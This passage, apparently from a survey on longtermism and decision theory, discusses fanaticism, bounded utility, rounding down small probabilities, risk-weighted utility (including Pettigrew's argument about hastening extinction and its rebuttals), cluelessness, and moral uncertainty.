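Bounded utility is the most orthodox way to avoid fanaticism. We still multiply by probabilities and add up, but we measure outcomes on a scale with a ceiling. Suppose *n* more years of happy life have a utility of *n*/(*n* + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A hundred years is worth 0.5 and 100,000 years is worth 0.999001. Someone with this scale accepts the devil's first five trades but refuses the sixth, whatever the prize, because even a utility of 1 would not quite make up for losing 0.1% of their chance.

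This caution can be extreme even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin. One gives 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10<sup>80</sup> years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10<sup>10</sup> years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra years, so the first gamble is better.

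If a ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, our choices also depend on people we can't affect. Suppose the world already contains 100 times the value needed to get halfway to the ceiling. On a scale of the same shape, an extra good life then adds about 10,000 times less utility than it would in an empty world. Rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty could then count for almost nothing if there were already enough good lives in other galaxies.

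A ceiling can even make a long shot the better choice. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the historians of a utopia are nearly certain that its past was happy, but can't rule out that an earlier generation faked the records. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, in which case the world has contained almost nothing of value. With the same numbers as before, an action that helps one person only if the records are fake is worth as much as one that helps about 100 people only if the records are genuine.

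Small cuts in extinction risk can remain very valuable for the same reason. Suppose extinction would leave a history of ten billion lives and survival would bring the total to 10<sup>14</sup>. Let *n* lives have a utility of *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), so that extinction is worth 0.5 and survival 0.9999. If the risk is 1%, cutting it by one in two million, as the asteroid system discussed earlier would, is worth as much as saving a million lives for certain. By expected value it is worth 50 million lives. The ceiling lowers the figure but leaves it very large, because the people we save for certain will probably live in a world that is already close to the ceiling, where they add little utility. If the risk is 50%, they are much less likely to live in such a world, and the cut is worth only 20,000 lives.

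A stricter rule would always rank a large enough sure benefit above a small enough change in probability. Tarsney proves that, unless there is a best possible outcome, such a rule implies that some lottery is better than itself. Suppose that, under the rule, it is better to gain one unit of value for certain even if this brings a one-in-1,000 chance of losing any amount, however large. Imagine a lottery with 1,000 equally likely outcomes. We add one unit to every outcome and take 1,000 units from the first, which the rule counts as an improvement. We then add one unit to every outcome again and take 1,000 units from the second, and so on. After 1,000 of these changes, every outcome has gained and lost 1,000 units, so we have the lottery we started with. A rule that ignored only chances below one in a trillion would have the same problem, though it would take a trillion changes to return to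 the start.

### Where would we draw the line?

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. Smith argues that people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any rule for making decisions has to tolerate small errors. If we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, he concludes, we may also ignore those within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error too. We could then ignore probabilities up to twice the original margin, then three times, and eventually all of them.

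Monton points out that each of us lives only once. Maximising expected value works well if we make the same kind of choice often enough for luck to even out, but life is too short for that when the chances are tiny. Someone who took a one-in-two-million gamble every day for 80 years would have about a 1.5% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson answers that morality is about how the whole world goes, and that countless people make such choices. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time. These replies work best when the gambles are independent. If thousands of donors bet that humanity can settle the galaxy, and it can't, they all lose.

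It is also unclear what counts as one outcome. A 5% risk of nuclear war is made up of many possible wars that start on different days and destroy different cities. Each may have a probability below one in a million, but it would be absurd to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a better version called tail discounting. It ignores only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to some total probability such as 0.01%, except to break ties. This avoids the problem with nuclear war, but it makes the cutoff matter far too much. Under this rule, a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives that falls just below the cutoff is no better than a chance of creating one good life that falls just above it.

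Tail discounting also treats existential risks very unevenly. Someone who ignores the worst 0.01% of outcomes would disregard a one-in-a-million risk of an asteroid impact if it were the only threat. But if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, they would count even a tiny reduction in that risk in full, because the reduction would fall outside the 0.01% they ignore. Tarsney adds, citing the philosopher Petra Kosonen, that people who discount this way can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than another series available to them.

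Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues instead that our evidence often isn't precise enough to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that in some of these cases we have good reason to round the probability down to zero. This argument gives us no reason to ignore small chances that we know precisely, such as the chance of winning a fair lottery. It seems a reasonable response to the mugger, but a donor could answer it by showing how their money reduced a risk.

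### Does reason require either attitude?

Tarsney concludes that neither extreme is rational. Full fanaticism fails because it ranks some gambles above every prize they could yield, and a general rule against small changes in probability fails because it is circular. He thinks reason permits a wide range of attitudes between these extremes. One person may have a ceiling so high that they follow expected value in every realistic choice, and another may have a much lower one. A third may have no settled preference between a sure benefit and some long shots.

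This third person has to make consistent choices. For example, if they keep a prize they have won instead of exchanging it for a new game, they shouldn't later swap the prize for something clearly worse than that game. They also can't plan to exchange every prize they might win.

This permissive view avoids the worst results of the others, but it implies that someone who gambles away a good future for a one-in-a-googol chance of a better one isn't necessarily irrational. It also gives little guidance to people deciding whether to fund bed nets or asteroid defence.

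An argument by Tarsney reduces this second problem. Most of the value in the world is in lives that a given choice can't affect, including those of past people and animals and perhaps distant aliens, and we are very unsure how much value those lives contain. Tarsney proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another, enough of this background uncertainty will make the first option stochastically dominate the second. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance as a rule for choosing must then take the first option, however cautious they are.

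The reason is roughly as follows. Suppose we would like the world to reach a certain total amount of value. Saving one life brings the world up to that total only if the rest of the world falls short by less than one life. If the value of the rest is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of a billion lives, the chance of this is about one in a billion. A long shot with a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous gain brings the world up to the total whenever it succeeds and the world would otherwise have fallen short. For a total in the middle of the range, the chance of that is about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. If the probability distribution for the value of the rest of the world has heavy enough tails, the long shot also does better for every other total.

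As a rough rule, a long shot dominates a sure benefit if its chance of success is greater than the benefit divided by the spread of background value (the width of the middle half of the possibilities). Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about past humans alone gives a spread of billions of lives. Past animals make it far larger, since we don't know how many there were or whether their lives were good.

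He applies this to a donor with $3,500, about enough to save one life through a good health programme. On pessimistic assumptions, spending the same money on biosecurity lowers the chance of extinction this century by about 1.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. On a more optimistic estimate, in which $100 billion removes one percentage point of risk, the reduction is 3.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Tarsney also assumes only a one-in-100 chance that survivors would achieve most of what they could, which reduces these figures to 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> and 3.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. If the spread is 10<sup>14</sup> lives, the long shot needs a chance of about 10<sup>−14</sup>, which lies between the two. Even giving the optimistic estimate only 1% credence puts the chance above that threshold, and Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably favour the long shot.

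The argument is ingenious but relies heavily on the animals. With a spread of only a billion lives, the long shot would need a chance of 10<sup>−9</sup>, and even the optimistic figure is nearly 300 times too low. The argument also assumes that we add up value across all lives, and it makes our choice depend on lives we can't affect, which is what Wilkinson objected to. A cautious donor who learned exactly how many mice had ever lived and how happy they were might lose their reason for preferring biosecurity to bed nets.

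The argument doesn't support every long shot either. There is always a minute chance that you are carrying, without symptoms, a new pathogen that could kill everyone. If the future is valuable enough, maximizing expected value might require you to wear full protective equipment to work and never eat in a restaurant again. But the chance is probably too small relative to the sacrifice for dominance to require this.

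### Is existential risk a tiny probability?

On most estimates, the probability of an existential catastrophe isn't tiny. Ord puts it at one in six over the next century. In a forecasting study that Tarsney cites, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting nearer events) gave 1%. Acting on even the lowest of these estimates doesn't seem fanatical, since people reasonably take precautions against a 1% chance of their own death.

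The probability that someone's money makes the difference depends on how much they spend. Shulman and Thornley's package, described earlier, costs $400 billion and reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The table divides that reduction among smaller contributors, assuming every dollar reduces the risk equally.

| Contributor | Spending | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
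| A government that pays for everything | $400 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| A large foundation | $1 billion | 1 in 400,000 |
| An individual donor | $3,500 | 1 in 114 billion |

Under a rule that ignored any change below one in a million, the government should pay but the donor should not. Yet 114 million such donors could together pay for the whole package and achieve as much as the government. If they all followed the rule, none of them would give.

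Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, compares the donor to a voter. The voter's preferred candidate may have a 50% chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Likewise, humanity may well survive with or without the donor's help. The donor gives up saving the life that $3,500 could have saved and slightly improves humanity's prospects, which is very different from staking a good future on a one-in-a-googol chance.

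The donor may in fact have more than a tiny chance of making a difference. Tarsney notes that if history is very sensitive to small events, everything we do may have a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing one, with only a tiny gap between the two. A rule to ignore small chances of making a difference would then not apply, and a rule to ignore small gaps would be circular in the way described above.

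If the case for reducing the risk depends on the future being astronomically large, the chance of success is smaller still. Even if a government reduces the risk by one in 1,000, and survivors would have a 0.1% chance of ever filling the Solar System, the government has only a one-in-a-million chance of securing that future. Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending doesn't depend on such a future, because they estimate that the benefits to living citizens already cover the cost. A donor's case may not depend on it either, since Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI still implied a cost of only $2,000 a life with a constant 20% risk per century.

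Some of Bostrom's claims do depend on expected value reasoning. Russell reads him as implying that cutting existential risk by 10<sup>−24</sup> is better than directly saving 100,000 lives. Even if the spread of background value is 10<sup>14</sup> lives, stochastic dominance would favour cutting the risk only if the cut were larger than about 10<sup>−9</sup>. People who would rather save the 100,000 lives depart from expected value but don't violate stochastic dominance.

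## What changes if we are averse to risk, or unsure of the probabilities or of the moral theory?

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +20, so someone who maximises expected value prefers survival. A more cautious person might think a 40% chance of −100 is too much to risk.

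A bounded utility scale can express caution by making very large gains count for less. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the value of each outcome alone and changes how much the probabilities count. We begin with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares the chance, survival scores

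−100 + 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 200 = −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28,

so extinction is better. On this rule the chance of the good future would have to be at least 71% for survival to be worth the risk.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives an everyday example of this kind of caution. Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets as much pleasure from her two-hundredth species as from her first. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems perfectly rational for her to choose the first. Diminishing pleasure from extra species can't explain that choice.

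### A case for hastening extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's rule to the value of preventing extinction. His model has four possible futures, with values measured in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10<sup>4</sup> |
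| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10<sup>19</sup> |

A donor can lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or raise it by the same amount by funding an imaginary charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. Either way, the relative probabilities of the other three futures stay the same. In expected value, lowering the risk adds about a billion years of very happy life.

Suppose the donor is cautious and raises probabilities to the power of 1.5. This is less cautious than squaring them, and roughly as cautious as preferring 36 new birds for certain to an even chance of 100. The weight of the long happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the long miserable future rises from one in 10 million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, although it is 100 times less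 likely. Making survival more likely makes both futures more likely, so the donor should prefer the charity that works for extinction. Mogensen calculates that in this model any power above about 1.38 makes extinction better than survival.

Pettigrew stays neutral on whether we should accept this conclusion, but he expects many people to see it as a reason to reject the total view, or to reject the idea that only outcomes matter. The result is also sensitive to how good the happy future would be. If art and science had value of their own and made that future three times as good, the donor in the example would favor survival.

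### Whose attitude to risk should we use?

The argument so far applies only to cautious people, but Pettigrew's second argument is meant for everybody. In his example, eight hikers are roped together on a mountain, and their leader has to decide whether to go on but can't ask the others. She knows that five would accept the risk of serious injury to reach the summit and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when we expose others to harm, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak goes further and holds that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. Most people are fairly cautious, and future people probably will be too, so even a bold donor might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

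Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the hiking case more simply by saying that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient generally is.

They add that our choices affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a couple's child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever the family lives, but would grow up cautious in the suburbs and fond of risk in the city. If we judge each gamble by the attitude of the child who would face it, we reach the implausible conclusion that the city is better even if life there would be slightly worse whichever way the gamble turned out.

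Mogensen (2024) gives the most careful reply in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, which examines what respecting people's risk attitudes would involve when a choice affects several of them. The table adapts his example. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the figures show the resulting welfare of Afryea and Beom-seok, who both square probabilities when weighing risks.

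| Tickets | Option 1: Afryea, Beom-seok | Option 2: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 90–99 | 5, 2 | 2, 5 |
| 100 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Option 1 scores 1.99 for Afryea and 0.02 for Beom-seok, and option 2 scores 2 and 0.05, so both prefer option 2. But total welfare is the same under both options whichever ticket comes up, so someone who cares only about total welfare has no reason to choose option 2 over option 1. If we choose option 2 out of respect for Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes, we are acting on something other than how good the outcomes are, whereas Pettigrew's argument was aimed at people who care only about outcomes.

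To respect each person's attitude to risk, we would have to work out how good the gamble is for each of them and then combine the results. We can't do this for people who exist in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. Nearly everyone affected by extinction is in that position.

Pettigrew replies that we only have to justify to people the attitude to risk we use, and can then apply it to total welfare. Mogensen answers that this would be a poor defence to offer Afryea and Beom-seok if we chose option 1. They could say that their shared attitude to risk made no difference to our choice, since any attitude would have ranked the two totals equally.

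### Is extinction the safe option?

None of this helps someone who is themselves cautious. But Mogensen points out that Pettigrew's model makes extinction look safer than it is, because it leaves out the wild animals that would remain and any AI or other successor we might have.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that extinction is the best protection against a miserable future. Working directly against permanent totalitarianism, for example, would replace some miserable futures with mediocre or happy ones, which is better than replacing them with extinction, no matter how averse to risk one is. They think humanity is very unlikely to end by everyone's free choice, and that any other way of hastening extinction would involve violence and make a miserable future more likely.

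They also find an odd consequence of Buchak's rule. Suppose two planets share the same fate, with a 70% chance that each has a future worth +100 and a 30% chance that each has one worth −100. If we square probabilities, one planet's future scores −2, so it is better for humanity to go extinct. But if humans delay their extinction, there is an even chance that they will learn how to stop a civilisation from arising on the other planet, which would be an improvement for the same reason. Counting both planets, extinction now scores −2 and delaying it scores −15.5. So under this rule it is worse to delay, even though it would be better to use the ability if humans had it.

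The most important reply for a cautious person concerns the rest of the universe. Suppose they care about total value everywhere, and don't know how much there is elsewhere. In the 60% example, let the value of everything else be equally likely to take any of *n* widely spaced levels, whatever happens to us. If we square probabilities, survival beats extinction by

20 − 48/*n*.

With one level this is −28, as before. With three levels it is +4, and with ten it is +15.2, close to the expected value of +20. The outcome of our own gamble rarely decides whether the whole world is among the worst or the best possible, so a cautious person has less reason to give the bad result more weight than the good one. Mogensen tests this on Pettigrew's model by adding a 20% chance that the rest of the universe contains a huge amount of happiness and a 20% chance that it contains as much misery. Survival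 is then better even for someone who raises probabilities to the power of 21.

Like Tarsney's argument about long shots, this argument makes our choice depend on lives we can't affect. Someone who thinks caution should apply only to what happens on Earth can ignore it.

We may also be unsure which rule for risk is correct. Mogensen notes that if Buchak's theory permits caution but doesn't require it, then maximising expected value is allowed under either theory, so someone who can't decide between them can safely do that. But if we must be cautious on behalf of future people, even partial belief in that duty can affect what we should choose. In the 60% example, someone who gives equal credence to both rules and averages their scores gets (20 − 28)/2 = −4, and should still prefer extinction.

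### When we can't tell which way an act pushes

In these examples we know the probabilities, but we don't know them all for the asteroid system discussed earlier. It would cut the risk of extinction by one in two million, but it could also be dangerous in the wrong hands. If misuse might add between zero and one in a million to the risk, the overall effect could be anywhere from a cut of one in two million to an increase of the same size, and we have hardly any evidence about where in that range it lies.

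Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* distinguishes this kind of problem from a more harmless one. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to a dictatorship, but we have no more reason to expect that than to expect it to prevent one, so it seems fair to ignore both possibilities. In the harder cases, we have specific reasons on each side and no idea how to weigh them. For example, bed nets save children, which may change later population sizes and the speed of economic growth, and either change could make future catastrophes more or less likely. We are clueless if we have no reasonable way to say which of two acts has better expected long-run effects.

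We can represent this uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an act saves 100 lives for certain and changes the risk of extinction by somewhere between −1 and +2 in a million. The table shows the range of the act's value, in lives, for different numbers of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Effect through extinction risk | With the 100 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
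| 10<sup>7</sup> | −20 to +10 | +80 to +110 |
| 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | −16,000 to +8,000 | −15,900 to +8,100 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | −2 × 10<sup>10</sup> to +10<sup>10</sup> | −2 × 10<sup>10</sup> to +10<sup>10</sup> |

When little is at stake, the act is good whatever its effect on extinction. When 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, we can't say whether it is good or bad, and raising the stakes only widens the range of values the act might have. A large future makes extinction risk more important, but we can't infer from its size whether a given act reduces that risk. We can learn this from evidence if it narrows the range until every value in it has the same sign.

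Someone who insists on a single probability could treat every value in the range as equally likely. The average is then an increase in risk of 0.5 in a million, so with 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake the expected loss would be five billion lives. But if they thought the favourable end of the range was much more likely, they might conclude that the act saves billions of lives in expectation. If the evidence supports neither view over the other, it is strange for so much to depend on the choice.

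Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers a more permissive approach, the maximality rule, which allows any act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. With 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, the rule allows us either to perform the act in the table or to refuse. The indirect effects of nearly everything we do are enormous and hard to foresee, so Mogensen argues that the rule is in tension with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Under the rule, even funding bed nets might not be a better choice than funding a charity that does far less measurable good.

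### Consequences nobody has thought of

The ranges in the table cover effects we have already imagined. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that our ignorance goes deeper:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that it would have the higher expected value in the eyes of an idealised version of ourselves who could weigh all the consequences.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is crude enough, we have no such reason in either direction.
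3. Our understanding is that crude, partly because there are important consequences we haven't thought of.

He concludes that concern for everyone's welfare, over all of space and time, never justifies preferring one act to another. He thinks some things still matter, since we can be guided by honesty or compassion. The argument builds on a method proposed by DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Under this method, we call one act better than another only if it is better under every plausible way of filling in what we don't know.

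Part of the evidence for step 3 is historical. People who try to improve the far future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a promising plan look harmful, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to think they have found them all.

An obvious reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Each new consideration we discover should also change what we expect of those still hidden, which would upset the balance. This doesn't fully answer the reply, because we can reasonably expect a coin of unknown bias to land heads half the time, even though every toss will change our estimate. But we have already seen many considerations, and they were a biased sample because people notice the ones that interest them, so it is hard to say what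 an even-handed estimate would now be.

In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry selected from an essay competition (Tremlett and Aldred 2026, *Announcing*), DiGiovanni asks where we should stop trusting our best guesses. He trusts them in everyday life, even though we overlook things there too, but not about the good of the whole universe. His test is whether the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The test is sensible, but it has to be applied case by case, and it seems unlikely that every pair of acts would fail it.

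*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* rejects step 1. It accepts that we can't tell whether habitat loss raises or lowers total welfare, since we don't know whether the animals' lives were good. But it denies that impartial reasons must rest on an estimate of that total. On this approach, the suffering a pandemic would cause could be an impartial reason to prevent it, even if we had no idea of its effects in a million years. DiGiovanni recognises a similar option, setting aside the effects we are clueless about, and thinks it would arguably lead us to prioritise people alive now.

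Others object to calling acts incomparable at all. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagines that you have no preference between two very different prizes, and that adding a dollar to either wouldn't change this. A coin toss decides which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, and someone then adds a dollar to the right box. You should surely take the right box, since it gives you the same chances plus a dollar. Yet you know that if you looked inside, you would have no preference. DiGiovanni replies that we can't learn from such puzzles which act has better consequences. He is right, but the puzzles do show that suspending judgment has its own problems.

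### Choosing what does well enough

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss robust satisficing, a rule that policy planners use when they can't agree on probabilities. They set a standard for an acceptable result and choose the option that meets it in the widest range of scenarios. The table gives invented results for three programmes, in lives saved.

| Programme | Danger soon passes | Danger continues | Programme partly backfires | Threat was never real |
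|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious plan to prevent extinction | 1,000,000 | 250 | −2,000 | 0 |
| Better monitoring of new diseases | 50,000 | 400 | 200 | 150 |
| Bed nets | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

If saving 200 lives is good enough, bed nets meet that standard in all four scenarios, monitoring in three and the ambitious plan in two. The ambitious plan would have the highest expected value if the first scenario had even a 1% chance and the second had the other 99%.

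The rule makes sense for someone who must decide but doesn't trust any particular set of probabilities. But its result depends on the standard we set. If the standard is 300 lives, monitoring is best and bed nets fall short in every scenario. The result also depends on how we divide up the scenarios. If we split the first scenario into five versions, the rule credits the ambitious plan five times instead of once, much as if we had made that scenario more probable.

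Cluelessness is also a problem in the bottom row, where bed nets have the same value everywhere only because their long-run effects are left out. DiGiovanni makes a related point about Thorstad and Mogensen's proposal to rely on simple rules of thumb. If we want to do the most good overall, we need some reason to believe that the rule leads to good consequences. Someone who wants a defensible policy for the next fifty years needs much less justification for the rule.

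### Weighing moral theories against each other

We can be unsure about morality as well as about facts. In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord propose treating both kinds of uncertainty in much the same way. Under each moral theory, an act has some "choiceworthiness", their term for the strength of the moral reasons for doing it. For each act, we multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by our credence in that theory, then add up the results. We choose the act with the highest total.

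Suppose we have 1% credence in a theory that values humanity's future at a million present lives, and 99% in one that gives it no value. If a present life is worth the same on both theories, the future counts for

0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000 present lives.

We should then prevent extinction rather than save 1,000 people, although we are almost sure that the future has no value.

But the theories may not share a unit of value. If they don't, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling them so that theories with equal credence get equal weight. In a choice between two acts, the act a theory ranks higher scores 1 and the other scores 0. Weighted by credence, preventing extinction then scores 0.01 and saving the 1,000 people scores 0.99. The same credences now favour saving the 1,000 people, and would still do so if the first theory valued the future at a trillion lives.

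The choice of unit matters even if we never rescale. Suppose the second theory values the future at one present life instead of nothing. Measured in present lives, the future is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 10,001. If we instead use the future as the unit, a present life is worth a millionth of it on the first theory and all of it on the second, which averages to about 0.99. The future is then worth only slightly more than one present life.

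This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you have picked one at random. Swapping gains you nothing on average, because you are equally likely to hold the smaller sum or the larger one. If you instead treat the contents of your envelope as a fixed unit, the other envelope seems to be worth 1.25 times yours on average, since it is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much. That mistake would lead you to swap, and then to swap back for the same reason.

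We can solve this for money by counting in pounds, but for moral theories we have to argue about what stays the same across them. If two theories agree on why a present life matters and disagree only about people who don't yet exist, a present life is the natural unit. But someone who thinks morality is about what we owe to particular people may give a present life a kind of importance that it lacks on the total view. It is then much less clear that the theories share this unit.

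### When theories that favour large populations take over

Greaves and Ord argued in 2017 that the exact exchange rate between some theories stops mattering in a large enough world. Suppose we can add someone with welfare 10 to a world where the average is 30. On the total view, this is a gain of 10 however many people already exist. On the average view, it is a loss of about 20/*N*, where *N* is the existing population, so the loss shrinks as the population grows.

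Let us treat one point of average welfare as equal to a billion points of total welfare, and give the average view 99% credence. With a billion people, the average view's loss is worth 20 points, so we shouldn't add the new person. With a trillion people, the loss is worth only 0.02 points. The expected gain is then

0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ +0.08,

so we should. The switch comes at about 200 billion people, not far above the number who have ever lived. A different exchange rate would move this point, but as long as the rate is fixed, the total view wins in a large enough world. Critical-level views do too, because they are also additive.

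Mogensen thinks that fixing the exchange rate is a bigger assumption than it seems. Suppose instead that raising everyone's welfare by one point matters equally on both theories. Then one point of average welfare is worth *N* points of total welfare, and the average view's loss stays at about 20 points whatever the world's size. Rescaling the theories so that they have equal influence also stops the total view from dominating.

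Mogensen also notes that a mixture of the total view and a critical-level view behaves like a critical-level view with a lower threshold, assuming that both measure value in the same unit. In the earlier example, 100 billion future people had welfare 30 and one possible threshold was 40. Someone with 50% credence in each view would use a threshold of 20 and want those people to exist. Someone with 80% credence in the critical-level view would use a threshold of 32 and prefer extinction. Since hardly anyone defends a threshold below zero on views of this kind, uncertainty between them can only make the future look worse than it does on the total view.

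### Can an unlikely theory decide everything?

If we maximise expected choiceworthiness, a theory we think is almost certainly false can determine what we should do if it assigns high enough stakes. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates this with 99.999% credence in a moderate theory and 0.001% in an extreme one. The moderate theory gives one act a score of 10 and the other 5. The extreme theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. The second act therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness, about 15 compared with 10 for the first.

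MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond that this is the ordinary problem of fanaticism, so any solution that works for uncertainty about facts should also work for uncertainty about moral theories. Baker doubts this. Buchak's rule doesn't help, because squaring the 0.001% only means that the extreme theory needs stakes 100,000 times higher. We can't require every theory to have a ceiling either, because the total view has none and we can't be certain that it is false.

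We could apply bounded utility to the scores themselves, which gives the right answer in Baker's example. But suppose we have 49% credence in a theory on which 100,000 units are at stake, and 51% in one on which 10,000 are. If both figures are near the ceiling, we would follow the second theory, although ten times as much is at stake if the first is true. Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to use a ceiling. If they weigh that question by how much is at stake, they may end up following the view without a ceiling, and therefore the extreme theory.

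Baker argues that moral theories are harder to rule out than the mugger's promise of astronomical rewards, so we may not be able to ignore them on the grounds that we know them to be false. For any theory, we can describe another that gives the same verdict on every act, but on which everything matters a million times more. No example could count against only one of them. The view that only present people count also has an amplified version, so this gives no special advantage to theories that value the future. But it does mean that the result depends on how quickly our credence falls as the claimed stakes rise, as it did with ever larger futures.

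Rescaling the theories prevents extreme ones from dominating the decision, but Baker thinks it goes too far. Suppose someone is equally unsure whether they have a demanding duty to relieve poverty or should take life easy, as followers of the joke religion Dudeism believe. Most of us would say they should give a lot to the poor, because much more is at stake if the duty is real. If rescaling gives both views equal influence on the decision, that difference in stakes disappears.

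Baker concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness is much less plausible than it seemed, and that rival approaches have the advantage of not being fanatical. One is to act on the theory in which we have most credence. In the earlier example this is the 99% theory, so we would ignore the future. But if that 99% were divided equally among a hundred slightly different theories, each would have only 0.99%, and we would act on the theory that values the future, which has 1%. Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to our credence, and the delegates bargain. Delegates for the hundred similar theories could vote together, so dividing the 99% among them would make little difference. The delegate for the theory that values the future would have one seat in a hundred, and might trade votes on other questions for some spending on extinction risk.
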